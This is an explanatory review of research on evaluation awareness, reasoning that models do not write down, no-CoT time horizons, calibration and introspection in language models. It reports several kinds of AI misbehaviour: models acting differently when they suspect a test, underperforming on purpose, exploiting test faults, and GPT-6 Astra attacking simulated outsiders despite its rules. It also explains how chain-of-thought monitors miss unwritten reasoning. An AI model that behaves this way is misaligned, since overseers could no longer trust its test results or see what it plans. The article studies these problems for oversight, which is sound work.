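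The overall result is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting as half. A model that cannot tell them apart gets 0.5, and one that separates them perfectly gets 1. The 12 models in the study ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

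These scores also have an elicitation gap. Questions that worked well for one model sometimes worked barely better than chance for another, so Li and colleagues chose up to five questions for each model from a pool of 20. Using the same set for all models lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08. The results also depend on how many of the ordinary records were written by Claude Opus 4.5, because every model rated its conversations the least test-like. The researchers partly corrected for this.

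The study measures whether models can recognise a test when asked. Other researchers read what models write to see whether they consider the question unprompted. In OpenAI's simulation of its employees' coding tasks, a monitor looked for signs of evaluation awareness in the chain of thought. Apollo Research looked for the same signs in its own scenarios. Anthropic instead examined signs inside the network and counted only cases where they seemed connected to something the model chose to do. Anthropic's figures come from its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, as quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

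| Setting | Sign counted | Newer model | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's simulated coding work | Awareness in written reasoning | GPT-6 Astra, 9.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.8% |
| Apollo's scenarios, at equal reasoning effort | Awareness in written reasoning | GPT-6 Astra, 41.1% | GPT-5.5, 27.7% |
| Anthropic's automated audits | Internal signs linked to a choice | Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% | Claude Opus 5.5, 36% |

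All three comparisons show an increase, but the percentages are not directly comparable. Astra's rate in the simulated coding work was a quarter of its rate in Apollo's scenarios, where it reached 50.6% at the highest reasoning effort. The gap may arise because Apollo designs its scenarios to tempt a model into misconduct, and few ordinary coding tasks resemble them. The written rates may also understate how often models recognise a test, since a model can do so without mentioning it.

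Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined whether six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters recognize tests without saying so. Probes of each model's internal activity could separate test questions from real users' prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign that it was aware of being tested. Prompts that produced more test-like internal activity were hardly more likely to lead a model to write about being in a test, with a correlation below 0.19 for every model.

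These numbers do not prove that the models recognised the tests without saying so. Benchmark questions differ from real users' messages in style and subject, and a probe could pick up those differences even if the network does not use them. Heidari and colleagues did find some connection between the internal activity and what the models write. Artificially shifting that activity towards the test-like side made the models write about tests more often.

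Measures of evaluation awareness may reflect more than one ability. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures across open models and found that only one of 15 correlations was statistically significant. Evaluation awareness seems to have at least three weakly connected parts, so a low score on one measure is poor evidence of a low score on another.

### Effects on scores for conduct and for ability

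A model that recognises a test of its conduct may behave better because it is being watched, or worse if it infers that its actions have no real consequences. In either case, the score is a poor guide to its conduct in ordinary use. Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour in Astra but thought that these rates "do not provide substantial evidence" either way, because the model showed so much evaluation awareness and testing lasted only three days. Heidari and colleagues mention another case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's conduct at all because the model's outputs so often mentioned being tested.

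OpenAI tried to estimate the effect of awareness of being tested using simulated coding work. Across 54,218 tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misconduct than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had written about a test, the reduction was about 57%. The awareness Astra expressed in writing therefore does not explain its better record, but unwritten awareness still could. The comparison also rests on only 34 flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

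A model's comments about a test can also explain its behaviour poorly. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated outsiders in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules more explicitly prohibited using it. Astra often wrote that its surroundings might be fake, but the institute could not yet tell how much this affected its actions.

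If Astra attacked only when it correctly recognised a simulation, the attacks would be weaker evidence about real situations. There is reason to doubt that it did, because Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model has written that nothing is real.

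Anthropic's 43% figure has a similar gap. It covers cases in which awareness appeared to affect a choice, but cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Readers can't correct the conduct scores without knowing whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 more or less careful in most of those cases.

Ability scores are different, because a model that recognises a mathematics test still has to solve it. Awareness could raise the score if the model exploits a fault in the test, as some models did in METR's software tasks, or lower it if the model deliberately does badly. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) demonstrates the second effect under artificial conditions. The researchers searched for contexts that would make models more aware of being tested, and the models underperformed more in them. Programming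 was largely an exception, as some models wrote that they intended to do badly but still produced correct code.

Awareness of being tested can lower a model's ability scores when deliberately provoked, but this does not show how much it lowers them in an ordinary test. Most of the evidence about leading models concerns conduct rather than ability. To measure the effect on ability, testers could give a model equally difficult tasks in two forms, some resembling a benchmark and others a user's everyday request, and score both with the same checker. Detecting a small effect would take many tasks. If the model solved 80% of the everyday tasks and 74% of the test-like ones, testers would need about 400 of each to distinguish the difference from chance.

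## Reasoning that models do not write down

Unwritten reasoning is problem-solving inside the network that leaves no readable steps in the chain of thought. All language models do some of it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added 36 and 59. How much they can do matters for oversight, because people who read a chain of thought to check what a model is planning cannot see plans it forms without writing them down. Software that searches a chain of thought for signs of evaluation awareness can likewise find only what the model writes.

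### Why each token allows only so many steps

A network passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced. In a network with 32 layers, information therefore goes through at most 32 stages before the network produces the next token. A longer prompt adds positions that the network processes in parallel, which allows more calculation in total but not a longer sequence of steps that depend on each other.

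Writing a token gets around the limit, because the next pass starts again at the first layer with that token in its input. A model that writes 1,000 tokens makes 1,000 passes, each of which can build on the ones before.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) ask models questions such as which letter comes last in the name of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state. The first step is to recall the capital, Chandigarh, and the second is to find its last letter, "h". A model that works in writing can first write "The capital is Chandigarh", which makes the name part of its input and leaves only the second step.

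A model that must answer at once has to do both steps in a single pass. Some layers retrieve the city, and later layers work out its last letter. If the model retrieves the city only in a late layer, too few layers may be left for the second step, even if the model could do each step separately. Brauer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on two-step questions that supports this account. When researchers copied activations from a late layer back into an early one, giving the model more layers to work with, up to 66% of its wrong answers became correct.

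### Tasks that require a chain

For some tasks, researchers can prove that a model needs written steps no matter how much it is trained. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, September 2026) presents three such theorems. It treats one pass through a network as a "shallow" calculation, one whose number of stages stays the same however long the input is. The "ceiling" of a task is the best accuracy any shallow calculation can reach on it, averaged over the possible inputs.

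A model that writes down no intermediate steps has a high ceiling on its accuracy at counting the even numbers in a list, because a network can examine all the numbers at once. Now suppose the model must work out where five cups in a row end up after a long list of shuffles, each one of 60 permitted rearrangements. The effect of each shuffle depends on where the previous ones left the cups. Citing an earlier mathematical result, He and colleagues put the ceiling for long lists at 1 in 60, the same as guessing. A model that writes down the cups' positions after every shuffle can solve the task perfectly.

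The first theorem, "Necessity", concerns what happens when somebody replaces a model's chain of thought with text that does not depend on what the chain contained, such as a row of dots or a copy of the question. Accuracy then falls to the ceiling or below. The second, "Depth", states that no shallow calculation can produce the chain of a model that beats the ceiling, even approximately:

model's accuracy − ceiling ≤ imitation error

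The imitation error is 0 if the imitated chains have the same distribution as the model's own and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. If a model is right 95% of the time on a task with a ceiling of 40%, any shallow imitation of its chains has an error of at least 0.55. The steps in the model's chain must therefore build on one another. According to the third theorem, "Locality", a shallow calculation can read the answer from the question and the finished chain, so all the work that must be done in sequence is in the chain.

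The theorems assume a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, which without a chain answers after a fixed number of passes. A network that repeated its layers more often for longer inputs would not meet these conditions. The theorems also concern inputs that grow without limit, so they guarantee that a model without a chain will eventually fail at the cup task, but they do not establish whether it fails at ten shuffles or 10,000. Nor do they establish the limit for other tasks, and nobody knows what it is for competition mathematics.

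In the experiments, small transformers that wrote out each step solved lists of every length tested, from 8 to 128, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the written steps. Models trained to answer directly solved only short lists, though those with more layers could solve longer ones. On two sets of mathematics problems, erasing the written steps lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by 52 to 82 percentage points. Part of that drop may come from the unfamiliar situation, since these models had learned to write at length before answering.

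### Meaningless tokens that raise accuracy

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, contain no information about the question, but the Necessity theorem does not rule out that they help. Although they can't raise a model's performance above a task's ceiling, the model may be well below it, and filler gives the network more positions to calculate in.

In 2023, researchers who replaced written reasoning with dots found no benefit in the commercial models of the time. A year later, others showed that small transformers could learn to use such filler, but only with special training. More recent models benefit without that training. Brauer and colleagues cite a result by Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions from 18% to 34%.

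Their own study tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which had to answer without writing out their reasoning. The table shows the models' accuracy with and without filler.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 (%) | Kimi K2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to one recalled fact | 54 → 72 | not reported |
| Add two recalled facts | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Find the last letter of a recalled name | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
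| Solve a chain of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

Filler placed before the question did not help, which suggests that the models use the extra positions to process the question. Dots, numbers and letters in order helped about equally, but scrambled sequences helped less.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 leading models and found gains from filler of up to 13 percentage points. Their results also show that a gain does not prove the model was reasoning across the filler. For the open model Qwen3-235B, the kinds of filler that helped most with no solved examples in the prompt did harm with ten, and vice versa. In one multiplication test, the gain remained even when the researchers blocked the filler positions from using any earlier text, including the question, so the model could not have been using those positions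 to work on the problem. The filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention.

### Decoding what happens across the filler

Researchers have to look at a model's activations to find out whether it calculates across filler. Brauer and colleagues used the "logit lens", which converts the activations at any layer into tokens, as if that layer were the last one. They applied it to questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", where the model has to recall 74 and 6 and add them.

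With ten dots between question and answer, DeepSeek V3's activations typically represented the first number to be added at the first few dots and the second at later ones. When the model was right, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it was wrong, both numbers were usually still represented but the sum was not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add the numbers.

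A number could be present in the activations without affecting the answer. To test whether it did, the researchers took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the stored activations at the dots from the first question into the second. The first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second, and in 13% of cases the model gave it as its answer. The activations at the dots therefore influence the answer, although the model does not rely on them alone.

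The team also tried to recover the intermediate values without knowing them in advance. Their software removed whatever was common to all questions, then listed the 50 tokens most strongly represented across the filler. Another language model chose the likely values from this list, which recovered 82 to 94% of the intermediate values. Controls with the true values removed from the list showed that this model depended on finding them there and was not simply solving the problem itself.

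A chain of equations shows how this process differs from written reasoning. In a simplified version, ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, and the model must find 3da − 79. The intermediate values are 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its working, each value appeared in its activations just before the model wrote it. With dots instead, the values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers as when it answered immediately, but spread over more positions. As the theorems suggest, the dots gave the model more room for its ordinary one-pass calculation rather than acting as a hidden chain of thought. However, the researchers chose tasks with clear intermediate values, and less orderly reasoning might be much harder to decode.

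### Two-step recall in base models with 8 billion parameters

Smaller models can fail at much simpler unwritten reasoning. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 base models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. One test gave a model the birth years of three people, such as Ann, and then three statements that each linked another person to one of them, for example that Bob and Ann were born in the same year. The model had to complete a sentence giving Bob's birth year.

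Guessing among three years scores 33.3%, and almost all the models scored about that. The exceptions were the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which reached about 50% when the prompt contained nothing else. A model that solved a quarter of the questions and guessed the rest would get the same score. Most of the transformers' advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

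One of the 8-billion-parameter designs matched Llama 3.1 8B on standard benchmarks, although Llama was trained on 15 times as many tokens, so the models were not weak in general. A network with 32 layers also has enough layers for a two-step calculation. The result therefore shows that a network can have enough layers for such a calculation and still not learn to do it. Allen-Zhu thinks larger models may well learn the skill, and recommends including examples of such reasoning early in pre-training. The study did not test whether later training would produce the skill.

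### "Think Fast" and the three-minute estimate

These experiments use artificial tasks, so they do not show how much useful work a leading model can do without writing out its reasoning. In June 2026, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues tried to measure this in a study called "Think Fast", reported in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. "No-CoT" means without a chain of thought. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks, which included mathematics, programming, puzzles and tool use. They used prompts and output restrictions to stop the models from reasoning in writing before they answered.

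They then estimated how long each question takes a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. They had measured times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the rest from examples. They used these times and the models' results to calculate a 50% time horizon by METR's method.

GPT-5.5's horizon without a chain of thought was about three minutes. Across all the models, the horizon had doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. METR's horizon for software tasks, where models may reason in writing, doubled about twice as fast over a comparable period. Ward and colleagues say this is because most progress since GPT-4 came from written reasoning. Extending the trend gave a median forecast of about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

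To check the result without relying on human times, the researchers also measured difficulty by the smallest number of tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, needed to solve each question. GPT-5.5 managed questions that take o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time on this measure was 437 days. Both measures give a doubling time of roughly a year.

The three-minute figure is much less certain than the trend. Its 95% interval runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Some benchmarks include questions that a model can answer from memory, which would make the horizon too long as a measure of reasoning. But reasoning models do not usually answer immediately, and a better prompt might improve their results. Ward and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound.

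### GPT-6 Astra and the ten hypothetical benchmarks

GPT-6 Astra overtook the forecast within three months. In September, Greenblatt wrote that the model seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head" (TNW, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, 2026). The "Think Fast" team then ran Astra on 37 of their benchmarks and published the results in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. They prompted the model to give its final answer as the first token of its reply, and they recorded no hidden reasoning tokens.

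Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks. The largest gains were on tasks that need several dependent steps.

| Benchmark, answered without a chain of thought | GPT-5.5 (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 28 | 92 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1 | 55 |
| Following a series of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
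| KenKen number puzzles | 3 | 15 |

In the lookup test, Astra made no mistakes even with ten lookups in a row, whereas most of Allen-Zhu's small models could not reliably complete two steps.

These scores were hard to turn into a time horizon because Astra scored 98% or more on ten benchmarks, and the suite has few tasks long enough to show where Astra would start to fail. A curve fitted to the 31 benchmarks with short answers gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. When the team added ten hypothetical benchmarks, with tasks that would take people from two to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would get every question wrong, the estimate fell to 18.7 minutes.

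| Benchmarks in the fit | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 with short answers | 2.5 hours | 13 minutes to far beyond the suite's range | 60 seconds |
| The same, plus ten hypothetical | 18.7 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour | 1.5 minutes |
| All 37 | 4.1 hours | 35 minutes to 1,157 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| The same, plus ten hypothetical | 25.4 minutes | 13 minutes to 1.3 hours | 1.8 minutes |

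The estimate moves so much because failures on short tasks flatten the fitted curve, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6. Astra fails at many KenKen and sudoku puzzles, which people solve fairly quickly, yet makes almost no mistakes on some harder material, so the curve reaches 50% at task lengths with little data. The first fit implies that Astra, without writing anything down, would solve about 27% of tasks that take a person 96 hours. With the hypothetical benchmarks, this falls to about 4%.

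The second figure is more believable, but it rests on an assumption, not a measurement. When a reader of the post objected that the team had no evidence for the zeros, the team replied that Astra already does badly on some fairly short puzzles, so it would probably fail longer versions. That is reasonable, but it does not settle how many such benchmarks to add. In the team's checks, adding one hypothetical benchmark of 32-hour tasks gave a horizon of 1.6 hours, and adding 20 benchmarks starting at one hour gave 13 minutes. Leaving out the saturated benchmarks instead of adding new ones gave 9.2 minutes.

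The team judges that Astra's 50% horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, and almost certainly between eight minutes and an hour. The 80% horizon stays between one and two minutes in every version, because the suite contains many real tasks of that length. So the data show fairly well what Astra does reliably without writing down its reasoning, but the popular 50% figure depends on a guess about tasks that nobody has given it.

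An average over all subjects also hides large differences. Separate curves for each benchmark put Astra's horizon at about 15 seconds for KenKen and 24 minutes for competition mathematics. Adding 500 counting tokens to each mathematics question raised Astra's score by 12 percentage points, so the original score understated what Astra can do even without a chain of thought.

### The UK AI Security Institute's estimates

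The institute had independently estimated Astra's horizon at 30 minutes in September, using only mathematics. This agrees well with the other study's estimate of 24 minutes for competition mathematics (95% interval 17 to 41 minutes). It supports an overall figure of 15 to 40 minutes less strongly, because mathematics is one of Astra's best subjects.

In December, the institute returned to the question in a technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. According to an article about the report on the Chinese news site Ifeng, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. No model the institute had tested earlier got beyond problems of about six minutes.

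A change in the problems or in the estimated times could easily have produced the rise from 30 to 40 minutes, so the rise does not mean that Astra improved between September and December. The institute's minutes are also a different unit from those in "Think Fast". A problem that takes a strong student 40 minutes might take most people several hours, or they might not solve it at all.

Comparisons within each scale are safer. The institute's figures show an increase of nearly seven times over the best earlier model, and "Think Fast" gives a best guess for Astra that is between five and 13 times its estimate for GPT-5.5. The two sets of "Think Fast" measurements are about five months apart, and at one doubling a year the horizon should have grown by only a third in that time. Both sources therefore point to a sudden jump above the earlier trend, but one model is not enough to show whether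 the trend itself has become steeper.

### What drives the ability

In November, OpenAI examined the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), which compared the effects of pre-training, network design and reinforcement learning. Pachocki and colleagues found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base models have lower perplexity, meaning that they predict text better. Some changes to network design also improved this kind of reasoning.

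Unwritten reasoning is plausibly linked to prediction, because a base model predicts each token in a single pass. Much of its training text leaves out steps, as when a textbook prints an answer without the working, and the model can predict such an answer only by recalling it or calculating it within that pass. Baherwani and colleagues provide some indirect support. They tried to train Qwen3-235B to use filler tokens better, but neither reinforcement learning nor supervised fine-tuning produced a lasting benefit.

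OpenAI has published the perplexity of 13 base models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the logarithm of perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. If perplexity drives unwritten reasoning, one would expect a jump in that reasoning in 2026, so the timing also fits. But models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and to differ in other ways, so a correlation across models cannot show that perplexity is the cause.

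Network design may explain part of Astra's lead. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends each token through the same layers several times. Looping would give the model more sequential steps per token without adding weights. If the number of loops is fixed, the theorems still apply, and the model still fails at long enough cup problems, though it can handle longer ones than it could without looping.

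Researchers could test this explanation if they knew how many sequential steps each model can take. Arike describes a measure called "opaque serial depth", the longest path of calculation through a network that does not pass through a readable token. This measure would give an upper limit on the steps a model can take without writing, whereas a time horizon estimates how much a model achieves with the steps it has. Outsiders do not have the figure even for GPT-4. Arike wants every developer to publish it, since doing so would reveal little about a model's design beyond what competitors could already infer.

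## What models can report about themselves

People can ask a model about its reasoning even when that reasoning leaves no text to read. They can also ask which tasks it can do, which would take much less work than running a benchmark. These questions require different abilities. A model might be able to judge whether an answer is right but not predict whether it will succeed at a task it hasn't tried. It might do both and still be unable to report what is happening inside its network.

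### Confidence in an answer

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in ten answers and 60% in another ten. It is perfectly calibrated if nine of the first ten and six of the second ten are right. If only seven and four are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points in each group, so its calibration error is 0.20.

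A well-calibrated model can still be uninformative. If it states 75% confidence in all 20 answers and 15 are right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which five are wrong. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, which is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, usually with the AUROC. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The calibrated model that separates its answers into two groups scores 0.165, and the one that always states 75% scores 0.1875.

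ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished four-option questions. Some needed calculation or spatial reasoning, and others were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with Brier scores of 0.103. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

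Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% each time. That does not prove they were badly calibrated, because a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% would score 0.24. But a perfectly calibrated model has an expected score of at most 0.25, so Flash-Lite, which scored above that, was clearly miscalibrated.

The two best models look much worse on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 very hard questions. Calibration errors on it ranged from 34% to 89% in August 2025. In February 2026 the error was 46% for Opus 4.6 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to Scale AI figures reproduced in a wiki entry on the exam. Part of the reason is that Scale AI accepted only questions that several leading models of the time had failed, which favours questions with a tempting wrong answer.

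Calibration also varies between equally accurate models. In a chart-reading test by Sánchez (*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were both right 97.1% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 97.9% and 89.3%, respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average stated confidence was 97.8%, but it was right 84.3% of the time. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found a fairly low calibration error of 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 on proof exercises, although it was only 41% accurate.

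Working through a problem does not always make a model's confidence more accurate. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared models' confidence before and after they solved a problem. On logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error rose from 0.341 before to 0.472 after, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. Writing out an argument apparently made the model more confident whether or not the argument was sound.

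### Predicting success on longer tasks

Two studies measured self-prediction on tasks that take many steps. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 programming tasks that typically require changes to several files. After a model finished a task, a fresh copy of it inspected the result and estimated the probability that it was correct. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to estimate their probability of success before starting jobs that involve typing commands into a computer, such as configuring a service.

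| Model | When it gave the estimate | Predicted success (%) | Actual success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | After the work | 73 | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | After the work | 77 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | After the work | 61 | 27 |
| GLM-5.2 | Before the work | about 86 | 73 |
| Tmax-9B | Before the work | about 77 | 55 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Before the work | about 80 | 42 |

Every model overestimated its own performance, and predictions varied much less between models than results did. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, predicted slightly better performance than Tmax-9B but did considerably worse. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and the much stronger GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

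If a model always overestimates by about the same amount, a tester can correct for it. Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT-5.2-Codex with a standard statistical adjustment, which cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But no such adjustment can improve discrimination, which is how well the estimates separate successes from failures. The AUROC for estimates made after the work was only 0.51 to 0.58 across the three models (0.5 is chance). GPT-5.2-Codex's corrected estimates would be roughly 35% for almost every task. Telling the copy to look for bugs somewhat improved discrimination for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5, though the study was too small to establish this.

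Estimates made during the work were no better. Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% when it was a quarter of the way through a task to 17% when it was three quarters through, well below its actual success rate of 27%. The estimate fell slightly more on tasks where the model succeeded than on tasks where it failed.

Models' stated confidence is still connected to their decisions. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model could solve about half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to decline about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made roughly nothing. All the models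 chose fairly rationally given their own estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high.

Barkan and colleagues argue that a model sandbagging to hit a particular low score has to predict which questions it would get right, so an overconfident model would get too many wrong and score below its target. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve quickly.

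### Injecting a concept into the network

Models' reports about their internal states are difficult to check because independent evidence of those states is hard to find. When Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in schools, but it had used two parallel calculations. Its explanation was plausible and of a kind found in its training text.

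Introspection is accurate self-report caused by the internal state it describes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for it:

- **Accuracy:** the report has to be true.
- **Grounding:** a different internal state would have produced a different report. A model that calls itself a transformer only because it learned to in training is accurate but not grounded.
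- **Internality:** the model must not work out its state by reading its own output. After writing three sentences about bread, a model could infer that something had pushed it towards the subject.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the network has to register a fact about its state before reporting it. Suppose researchers push a network towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and add "love" only because that word has become likely.

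Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested these criteria by creating the internal state himself. He recorded a model's activations as it processed a request to talk about a word such as "bread", then subtracted the average activations for other words. The difference, v, is a pattern that stands for the concept. He then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In some trials he added the pattern to the activations h at one layer while the model processed the question and answered:

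h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the injection. Lindsey chooses whether to inject a concept and which one, so he can check accuracy and grounding directly. To test internality, he counts a trial as a success only if the model reports an injection before it mentions the concept. The evidence for metacognitive representation is indirect. A stronger tendency to say "bread" does not by itself make the model answer "yes" when asked whether anything has been injected, so some further step must connect the two.

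At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which suggests a false-alarm rate below about 3%. The injections did not make the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" cannot explain the result.

In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. Injections that were too strong produced garbled text. Even in successful trials, the model often added details that nobody could verify, such as that the thought felt unnatural. Explaining the experiment to the model also affected the results. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, two of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept.

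In another experiment, Lindsey inserted "bread" as Opus 4.1's reply where the word did not fit. When asked about it, the model called the reply an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for bread into the activations before that reply, the model tended to say it had intended the word. Its account of its intentions therefore depended on its earlier internal state, and a researcher could make the account false by changing that state.

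### Replications and rival explanations

Other researchers have since found the effect in models with published weights, but it depends heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed an earlier part of the conversation, then stopped before asking whether a concept had been injected. With a plain question, the probability of "yes" after an injection was 0.3%. Adding a text that explained how a model might access its earlier states raised this to 39.9%, while false alarms rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%.

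Accuracy at detecting injections ranged from 50.1% (chance) to 84% across 24 prompts. The best prompt asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient and included a long stretch of meaningless filler. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory text instead lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. So no single prompt can establish how well models in general detect injections.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the model's layers. In Qwen, the signal for "yes" was strongest around layer 60 of 64, then faded in the last few layers, so the model could answer "no" while its inner layers contained clear evidence of the injection. But in a control, injections also shifted the answers to some tricky unrelated questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points, which weakens the result.

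Models can sometimes detect that a concept has been injected without being able to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on two larger open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent answers, but it named the right concept in no more than 13.9% at any layer. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". The wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concept, which suggests that the model did not have even partial access to the content.

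The timing of the model's guesses supports the same conclusion. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while right ones often came later. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to answer, it detected injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects something unusual and then makes up the content, unless the continuing injection pushes it towards the right word. Their controls also showed some bias towards "yes". Under injection at one setting, Qwen3-235B answered "yes" 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injections more often than that.

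Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, offer a more sceptical explanation. In Lindsey's design, every injected trial is also unusual, so a model could do just as well by detecting only irregularity. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these as injections. When they offered "manipulated prompt" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably distinguish manipulated prompts from injections.

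This is good evidence against the claim that these models recognise injections as such, but weaker evidence against introspection in general, because a strange prompt also changes the internal state, and a model could detect the change without identifying its source. Singh and colleagues accept this, but argue that sensitivity to irregularity is not enough to count as self-monitoring, since a simple rule that responds to unusually large activations could produce the same answers.

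*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) suggests that the process is more complex than such a rule. In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers found a group of internal features that responds to injections in many directions and suppresses a second group, which otherwise produces the answer "no". The base model lacks this circuit and gave about as many false alarms as correct detections. In a second model, OLMo, the ability to distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one first appeared when training compared preferred answers with rejected ones.

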